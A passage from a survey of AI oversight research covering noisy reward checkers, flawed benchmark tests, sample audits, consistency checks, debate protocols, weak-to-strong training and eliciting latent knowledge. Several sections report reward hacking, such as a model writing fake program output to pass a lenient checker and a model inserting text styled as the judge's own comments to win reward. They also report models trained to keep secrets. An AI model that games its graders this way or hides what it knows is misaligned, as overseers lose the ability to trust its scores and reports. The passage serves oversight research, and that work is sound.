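The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct answers. The runs were too short to show whether those with a noisy checker would eventually have caught up.

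False acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same *J*, and the theory explains why. The training method, GRPO, divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, so learning depends on *J* divided by that standard deviation. Suppose 13% of a model's answers to a problem are correct. A checker that rejects 70% of those and accepts nothing wrong gives almost every answer a 0, so the standard deviation is small and the ratio is about 1.6. A checker that accepts everything correct and 70% of what is wrong produces a ratio of only about 0.7. The two ratios are equal when half the answers are correct, and above that point false rejections do more damage, so by this formula strict checkers suit weak models better than strong ones.

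### Measured rates of false rejection

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. They found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions in both groups.

A rule-based checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on 8,000 answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the key. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o nearly always agreed with people. When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest set of problems. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers. They typically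 fail by marking an answer such as "180 minutes" wrong because the key has "3 hours". The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solved more of the problems whose answers are hard to match by rule.

How often a checker rejects correct answers depends largely on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same set of correct answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The most lenient configuration rejected about 5% of the answers and the strictest about 46%.

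Some published figures measure the share of a checker's rejections that are mistakes, which can be confused with the false rejection rate. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The false rejection rate, *r*, is instead a share of all correct answers, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker rejects 63 of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones. Then 39% of its rejections are mistakes, but *r* is only 7%.

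For three checkers, Gupta and Joshi give both error rates, so we can calculate *J*:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on a standard set of mathematics problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on the same set | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, on other data | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

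Judges without an answer key have a harder task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge proposed solutions to problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. On hard problems, where people most want an AI system's help, a rejection may therefore reflect the judge's limits more than a flaw in the answer.

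### Software tests that reject valid repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and tests it never sees check whether the repair works. Three engineers screened each problem before the set's release in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

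- In 49, the tests demanded details of implementation that a valid repair didn't need.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 7, the flaws were of other kinds.

One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another problem, the description covered only one of three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

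The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the problems it reviewed from those its model kept failing. The figure is also the share of reviewed problems with unfair tests, not the share of correct repairs that failed.

Unfair tests can also reward a model for recall instead of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model equally good at programming that had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

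OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, while others have tests that incomplete repairs can pass. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. A result on this benchmark, whether a pass or a failure, therefore does not show whether a repair was correct.

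### What real rejections cost

False rejections by real checkers seem to do more lasting harm than the theory of random errors predicts. Xu, Li and colleagues trained models on 5,000 hard problems with eight attempts each. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, but the model had actually failed every attempt on only about 35%. The model could learn nothing from the other 15% or so, which were hard problems it had just managed to solve. When the researchers added a small language model to re-examine rejected answers, the final average score rose from about 51.8% to 54.5%.

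Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination, which raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Training for longer with the rule-based checker alone did not close the gap. That makes sense if the checker always rejects the same kinds of answer, because more attempts don't help with consistent errors as they would with random ones.

Even random errors can harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after developers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. Another model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although *J* was 0.4.

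### When the rejections fall on one method

A checker can have a moderate average rejection rate and still reject every correct answer that uses a particular method. Take the checker with *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.30, and suppose that 80% of a model's correct answers use method A and 20% use method B. The checker might reject 12.5% of the correct answers by method A and all of those by method B, which averages 30%. *J* is still 0.65 overall, but it is 0.825 for method A and −0.05 for method B. Correct answers by method B therefore earn less reward than wrong answers, so training will teach the model to stop using method B.

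*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how rejecting correct answers affects training, using two small models learning to add and subtract decimals. In one experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer that used a common marker for setting out equations. The models stopped using the marker, and their accuracy eventually reached about the same level as with an accurate checker. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, while the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both again learned the arithmetic, but later.

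So training removed a correct style, but this did little harm because the same sum can be set out in many ways. The experiment doesn't show what happens if the rejected method is the only one that solves certain problems. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training in that domain can't improve the model. A different experiment in the synthesis by Gupta and Joshi suggests more lasting harm. Its checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, and the model scored 20.4. When the researchers used a second checker to estimate the rejection rate during training and corrected for it, the model scored 31.2.

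Models may lose correct methods even when the checker treats all correct methods equally. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the correct method that is most common at the start displaces the others. If 60% of the correct answers use one method and 40% another, each round of training makes the first more common and the second rarer, because the model tries the first more often and so reinforces it more often. A checker that rejects correct answers using the rarer method would speed this up.

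Developers accept some false rejections because accepting wrong answers can ruin a model. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake program output and ended with accuracy below 1%, compared with about 86% after training with an accurate checker. A stricter checker doesn't always reject more correct answers, though. In a small comparison in Ray's *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), one mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and a stricter one accepted none, while both accepted all 40 correct ones. The stricter checker could read fewer formats, but the correct answers all happened to be in formats it could read.

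### Learning only from refutations

Some checkers can refute an answer but never certify one. This is true of the program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, and of a few sample tests run on a piece of code. Such a checker rarely rejects correct answers (*r* is near 0), but it may accept a large share of wrong ones (*a* is large), and ordinary training then rewards every wrong answer the checker misses.

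Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, proposed a method in November 2026 that learns only from the refutations. For each problem it works as follows:

1. The model produces 16 answers, and the checker refutes those in which it finds an error.
2. If it refutes all 16, the method skips the problem, because nothing indicates what the model should do instead.
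3. Otherwise, training makes each refuted answer less likely and never directly rewards the survivors.
4. The strength of each push is proportional to the share of answers that survived.

The penalty for a refuted answer is (2/β) log(1 + *q*<sup>β</sup>), where *q* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is 0.1. The pressure to reduce *q* further weakens as *q* falls, which keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The fourth step concentrates learning on problems of middling difficulty. The total push is largest, at 4, when 8 answers survive. It is 3 when 4 survive (12 pushes of strength ¼) or when 12 survive (4 pushes of strength ¾).

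The researchers trained two small models on programming, logic and mathematics problems. Before training, between 20% and 78% of the answers that the checkers failed to refute were wrong. For the smaller model, at least one of 16 attempts was correct an average of 46.9% of the time before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after the new method.

On one set of programming problems, GRPO solved 37.2% with one attempt, compared with 26.9% for the new method. With 512 attempts, GRPO solved 48.5% and the new method solved 67.0%. The untrained model solved 51.1% with 512 attempts, slightly more than GRPO, which fits the prediction that common methods crowd out rare ones.

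A correct answer among 512 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it, and a one-sided checker can't do that if wrong answers also pass. The new method makes correct answers more likely to appear but no easier to certify. It may still help if a better checker becomes available later or if someone can closely examine a few of the answers that pass.

The main comparison also used the same problems for training and testing. On other programming benchmarks, the new method still did better than GRPO, averaging 29.5% against 23.3% after training on one of the sets. It helped least in mathematics, where the checker was a copy of the model and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

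The method also assumes that refutations are reliable. Sample tests for programming contests pair inputs with required outputs, so a correct program should pass them. But tests like those in SWE-bench Verified can refute a valid repair because of a function's name, and training on such refutations would teach the model to avoid correct work.

### The pull towards what can be checked

Training with a checker favours answers the checker can recognise. Xu, Li and colleagues point out that developers also often leave out problems whose answers are in words or complicated notation, because rule-based checkers handle those badly.

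Training a model to write checkable answers can also limit its gains in accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had a strong model write solutions to grade-school math problems and trained a weaker model to judge them. The strong model sometimes had to write correct solutions that the judge would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, its attempts at correct solutions became easier for people to check quickly, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as when the researchers trained it for correctness alone. Training for correctness alone, however, led people in a hurry to make nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the solutions.

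This trade-off arises when the same piece of writing must both solve the problem and convince the checker. AI mathematics in 2026 often separated the two jobs. OpenAI published many of its 722 papers before their Lean code was finished, and Anthropic's agents formalized a theorem that Wiles had proved three decades earlier. Separating the jobs avoids the loss of accuracy, but someone still has to do the second job, and the result stays uncertified until then.

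In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training could help explain it, since a model gets far more reliable feedback on a proof than on a business plan. How wide the gap becomes depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones.

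The evidence from small models is mostly discouraging. Xu, Li and colleagues found that, even within mathematics, training on questions with easily checked answers led to poor performance on questions with hard-to-check answers. Xu, He and colleagues found that GRPO's gains on one set of programming problems mostly disappeared on other sets.

Replacing the answer key with a list of criteria makes more tasks checkable, but the list can leave out things that matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on criteria for good medical answers, with a strong language model as the judge. Other judges, who compared answers without seeing the criteria, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. After training, the answers met the criteria better but were apparently worse overall.

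None of these studies used a frontier model. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. These experiments can't rule out that larger models carry skills over better.

The gap is also hard to measure. Models are better at open-ended work than their scores suggest if graders reject correct answers to hard questions as often as Zhou and colleagues' judges did, but worse if graders reward answers that only look good. Finding out which is true would require comparing the graders' verdicts with what later proved to be right, which takes years for many open-ended tasks.

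## What evidence can stand in for a certificate?

Several kinds of evidence can make an uncertified answer more credible, such as a good record on similar answers or agreement between independent systems, but none fully replaces a certificate. Each depends on an assumption that is hard to confirm without a checker. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the methods had worked.

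### Auditing a sample

Many outputs lack a certificate only because checking them all would cost too much. An overseer can then pay experts to check a random sample and infer how reliable the rest are. If experts check 300 of an AI system's 10,000 results and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. That would mean at most about 100 results are wrong, though the audit doesn't show which ones.

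This inference requires the sample to come from all 10,000 results. Suppose experts can check only 6,000 of them, because the other 4,000 use concepts that nobody has formalized. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 from the 6,000 is evidence about the 4,000 only if the two groups are alike. If 20% of the 4,000 are wrong, the audit would miss all 800 errors. The groups may well differ, because a model trained with a checker got its most reliable feedback on outputs the checker could handle.

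Experts can sometimes directly audit the outputs that a checker could not certify. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a collection of AI-generated statements in Lean, some of which AI provers had failed to prove. Experts took a sample of these unproved statements and tried to prove each one from scratch. They proved 78% and failed on the other 22%, mostly because the statement lacked a necessary condition. So most of the sampled statements were correct, even though the AI provers could not certify them. But an auditor who had looked only at the statements the AI provers had proved would have found no false ones.

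The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent. *VeRA* (2026), which describes a system that generates new versions of competition mathematics problems, reports that 220 items all passed an expert audit. Treating the 209 generated versions as independent puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4%. But versions of the same problem share a program that computes the answer, so one mistake could affect them all. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the limit to 2.0%.

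An auditor may also check only part of a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and an auditor who checks five at random. The auditor misses both false claims 76% of the time. If half of all such documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each, a document that passes has only a 57% chance of being clean. Checking 20 claims would raise that to 80%.

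Audits require more checks as models improve. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines how many random checks it takes to establish that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If errors become half as common, detecting a miscalibration that is also half as large takes roughly four times as many checks. Auditors who can choose which inputs to test need fewer checks.

Auditors can save effort by reviewing mainly the decisions about which the model is least confident. The method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) limits unreviewed wrong decisions to a chosen share of all decisions in the long run. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although auditors then have to review more decisions. However, the guarantee assumes that auditors find every error in the decisions they review, so it does not extend to outputs that nobody can check.

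### Looking for contradictions

An overseer who can't check a single answer may still be able to check whether several answers fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) tests this approach on chess and forecasting. No human can reliably estimate the chance of winning from a complicated chess position, but a position and its mirror image should have the same chance if the reflection makes no difference to the rules. The chess engine Leela, which plays better than any human, sometimes gave the two very different chances. Strong inconsistencies appeared in about 0.01% of positions picked at random, but a search that kept modifying the most promising positions raised the rate to 0.4%.

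GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. For any two events *A* and *B*, the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* must equal the probability of *B* times the probability of *A* given *B*. The forecasts strongly violated this rule in more than half of the tests.

Later work measures incoherence by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a share price will rise tomorrow and an 80% chance that it won't. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on each outcome, for 30 cents and 80 cents, and promise $1 for the winning ticket. The bettor collects $1.10, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 10 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied this kind of test to conditional forecasts, among others. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) extends it to large sets of stock market forecasts and calculates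 the biggest profit a bettor could guarantee.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested scored very well on two simple coherence checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* found more incoherence when the events had richer logical relationships, even among models that were coherent on simpler tasks. The results also varied strongly with how the researchers asked for the forecasts.

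The more coherent models in that study also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A chess engine that gives every position a 50% chance would pass the mirror test perfectly and be useless. A forecaster who is certain of one detailed but false account of the future can answer every question about it without contradiction. Nobody could make a guaranteed profit betting against that forecaster without knowing what will happen, because coherent forecasts only have to fit some possible world.

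A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. The model in the share price example could lower the 30% to 20%, or the 80% to 70%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that other ways of removing contradictions tend to reduce accuracy. Its own method, which re-examines the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, improved both consistency and accuracy.

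Consistency checks can also reject correct answers when the rule being tested doesn't apply. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that human reviewers judged only 62% of 967 apparent inconsistencies to be real faults. Some false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model may call David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one answer and its author in another, and both are true.

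### Ruling out some of the answers

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), uses such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy.

Each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist for each one. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. If it isn't, the overseer records whether the AI system chose it. A correct answer never coincides with an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out. A wrong answer does so with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If *h* is the share of these questions on which the system chose the ruled-out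 option, its accuracy *A* is therefore

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*h*

With four options and *h* = 10%, the system is right about 70% of the time, although nobody has identified a single correct answer.

To be as precise as an ordinary test with an answer key, the estimate needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions, or about four times as many in this example. With 16 options (*K* = 16) and a system that is right 20% of the time (*A* = 0.2), it needs 71 times as many.

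Yin and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks. On summaries of medical papers, it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4%, with a standard deviation of more than 16 percentage points. They generated the specialists' verdicts from the answer keys, so these experiments confirm the statistics but don't show how often real specialists rule out the right answer.

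The method depends on choosing the specialist at random. If people could decide which option to rule out, they might pick obviously wrong ones. The AI system would almost never have chosen those, so *h* would be close to zero and the formula would give an accuracy near 100%. The method also requires the right answer to be on the list, which limits it to multiple-choice questions or problems that can be turned into them.

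Ruling out options can sometimes settle an individual case. If specialists correctly exclude three of four diagnoses and no fifth is possible, the fourth must be correct. With fewer exclusions, the overseer has an estimate of how often the system is right but cannot tell whether it is right about this patient.

### When several systems agree

An answer is more likely to be correct if two AI systems reach it separately, but how much more likely depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each system is right on 80% of questions with ten options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options, an answer they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right only 89% of the time.

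*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Adding another strong model may therefore provide less independent evidence than its accuracy suggests.

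Even a large number of models can agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 benchmark questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, every model gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. On some of these questions, the models may have been right and the answer key wrong, so agreement among models can also be a reason to recheck the key.

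Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It defines a model's error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two models both give each of a series of fair coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, though neither has made a mistake. The high correlations therefore partly reflect how unpredictable the events were. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

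In mathematics, a second derivation is strongest when it uses a different argument and reaches at least as strong a conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined the follow-up work on OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. One of those results is that it is hard to approximate the grid point closest to a given location in *n* dimensions, even to within a factor of *n*<sup>1/400</sup>. Song later gave a proof that this remains hard for factors up to almost *n*<sup>1/8</sup>. If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker conclusion follows even if OpenAI's argument contains a mistake.

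Other follow-ups confirmed less. OpenAI had disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou separately constructed a single pair that also refutes the conjecture, but it does not confirm that the infinite family exists. Zhou also used OpenAI's model Sol, so the two results may not be fully independent. A paper by Liu determined when one of OpenAI's inequalities is an equality, but this does not verify the inequality itself.

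Reviewers' objections need checking too. One early review of the ten proofs reported an error in a formula about quantum games and an apparent counterexample. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The original formula did not contain the error, and the reviewers withdrew the objection.

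### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who could not have found it alone. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one system has written a large program and the other claims it contains a bug. The critic points to one function, then one line, then one call to an outside library. The judge only has to look up what that library does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge in an idealized debate of this kind needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

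Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both sides may know that an argument is wrong but neither can locate the mistake. Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that *x* is prime, divide the numbers from 2 to *x* − 1 into ten intervals, and claim for each interval that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor *x* to say which. Challenging an interval at random will probably lead to a true statement.

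Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in the same way.
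4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person checks the last claim. Alice earns points whenever she has correctly identified the direction of Bob's error, and a larger error earns more.

In the prime number example, Bob can be sure that one of Alice's ten assertions is false and still give each of them a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will usually pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She earns very little, so training would not reward this kind of argument.

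Bob could also use low probabilities to attack a correct argument, so the protocol needs a stability condition. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority no longer supported it. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. But if a proof needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof almost certain to fail.

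Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win with a correct and stable argument if she can answer all the smaller claims. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against wrong arguments, including unstable ones. If Alice's answer is correct but she can find only unstable arguments for it, she loses. The protocol therefore gives up some completeness to preserve soundness, and the correct answers most likely to be rejected are those that rely on long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

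The result is theoretical, and its bound on the computing power Bob needs includes a factor that is already about a billion when Alice makes ten claims at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Does debate work in practice?

Experiments with simpler debates have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 people's judgements about little-known technologies. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still often wrong, and guessing would have been right half the time. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. Groups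 that used weighted voting reached 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently. When they weren't told to hold a particular belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for some of this inconsistency. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed.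 A single critique helped nearly as much as a longer exchange.

The format may also need to suit the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work step by step towards agreement instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3% but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%.

Debate may help more during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding text made to look like the judge's comments, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when rewards were based on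 the true answers. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak with the critic, which matters because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic could fool the judge too. At first it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the judge must have rejected many correct solutions. The researchers solved this problem by limiting the length of critiques, but that left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a judge may find it harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones in subjects where answers are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

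### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model can sometimes outperform the model whose answers it was trained on. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. They called this weak-to-strong generalization, and hoped that people could supervise more capable AI systems in a similar way.

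Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work because the stronger model already understands much of the task. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, they have no pattern to learn, so the model mostly learns what the correct labels have in common. But if the supervisor makes the same kind of mistake every time, the model can learn that too. Doctors who can't see a certain kind of tumour will label every scan that contains one as healthy, and a model that learns to predict their labels perfectly will do the same.

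The student is not guaranteed to do better. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a simple type of neural network and finds that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only under some conditions. An overseer who lacks correct answers can't easily tell whether those conditions hold.

### Asking what the model knows

A model may recognise a tumour that doctors can't see but still report a healthy scan, because it has learned to say what doctors would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model has recognised, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two give the same answers whenever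 people can judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them, even though they would disagree about the tumour.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes showing the model evaluators of varying quality during training, then asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model continuing the trend correctly beyond the best evaluator it has seen.

Other methods look for answers that fit together according to the model. A 2022 method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth would. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels a set of statements so that the labels are logically consistent and the model can predict each from the others. On some tasks, training on these labels has worked as well as training on correct ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence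 Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the model's existing expectations keep it from fitting a few examples too closely. This helps only to the extent that those expectations are accurate.

However, answers can fit together for reasons other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave such methods pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution in each pair at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether public statements were accurate, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Most methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

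Adding some easy questions with known answers sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across all the tests. The models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better. Canavan and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could see each failure. They warn that someone using these methods on questions people can't answer might not notice a failure until it had caused serious harm.

Tools for examining a model's internal workings can help. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes an AI auditor that tried to uncover secrets researchers had trained stronger models to keep. The auditor succeeded more often with information from such tools than with the models' answers alone. But the researchers could confirm each success because they had planted the secrets, and nobody could do that for knowledge that no human has. A model that deliberately hid what it knew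 would be a harder case for all of these methods.

### Which method suits which cause?

These methods help little with true statements that a given proof system cannot prove. A proof in a stronger system is better evidence for them. For the other three causes, the best method depends on which assumption an overseer has reason to accept.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|
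| Auditing a sample | The outputs that experts can check are like the rest | Long proofs and missing definitions, if experts can check some cases at extra cost; empirical claims, if some outcomes are known |
| Consistency checks | Errors tend to produce contradictions | Mainly empirical claims with no feasible test, and only to refute answers |
| Ruling out options | The right answer is on the list, and randomly chosen specialists rule out options correctly | Empirical claims with no feasible test, mostly to estimate average accuracy |
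| Agreement between systems | The systems don't share the same mistakes | Long proofs and missing definitions, especially if the arguments differ; empirical claims, more weakly |
| Debate | The judge can settle the final small claim, and someone can find a stable argument | Long proofs and missing definitions; empirical claims only if the evidence already exists |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | The supervisor's mistakes don't form a pattern that the stronger model learns | Empirical claims and long arguments that people can judge only imperfectly |
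| Eliciting latent knowledge | The model knows the answer, and the method picks out truth instead of something else | Potentially all three, but no current method is reliable |

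## When should an overseer act on an uncertified output?

An overseer should act on an uncertified output if it is likely enough to be correct, given how bad a mistake would be. To apply this rule, the overseer has to know how much a missing certificate lowers the probability that the output is correct, and how high that probability needs to be.

### What to infer from a missing certificate

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. The overseer tries to certify every output with a sound checker and succeeds for 720, or 80% of the correct ones. The remaining 280 are 180 correct outputs and all 100 wrong ones, so an uncertified output has a 180/280, or about 64%, chance of being correct.

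If checkers improve and the overseer obtains certificates for 98% of the correct outputs, 18 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones remain uncertified, so an uncertified output is correct only about 15% of the time. The AI system is as accurate as before, but a missing certificate is now much stronger evidence of an error, because a correct output would almost certainly have received one.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are correct and *c* is the share of correct outputs that receive a certificate, the probability is

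*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

| Correct outputs certified (*c*) | Outputs left uncertified, out of 1,000 | Chance that an uncertified output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 50% | 550 | 82% |
| 80% | 280 | 64% |
| 90% | 190 | 47% |
| 98% | 118 | 15% |

The better checker still helps overall, since it leaves only 118 outputs in doubt instead of 280.

The calculation applies only if somebody looked for a certificate. If nobody did, its absence is no evidence, and the probability stays at 90%. OpenAI released its mathematics papers in October while it was still formalizing some of them, so a paper's lack of Lean code was then little evidence of an error. If the company keeps trying to formalize the rest, the papers that still have no code a year later will deserve more suspicion.

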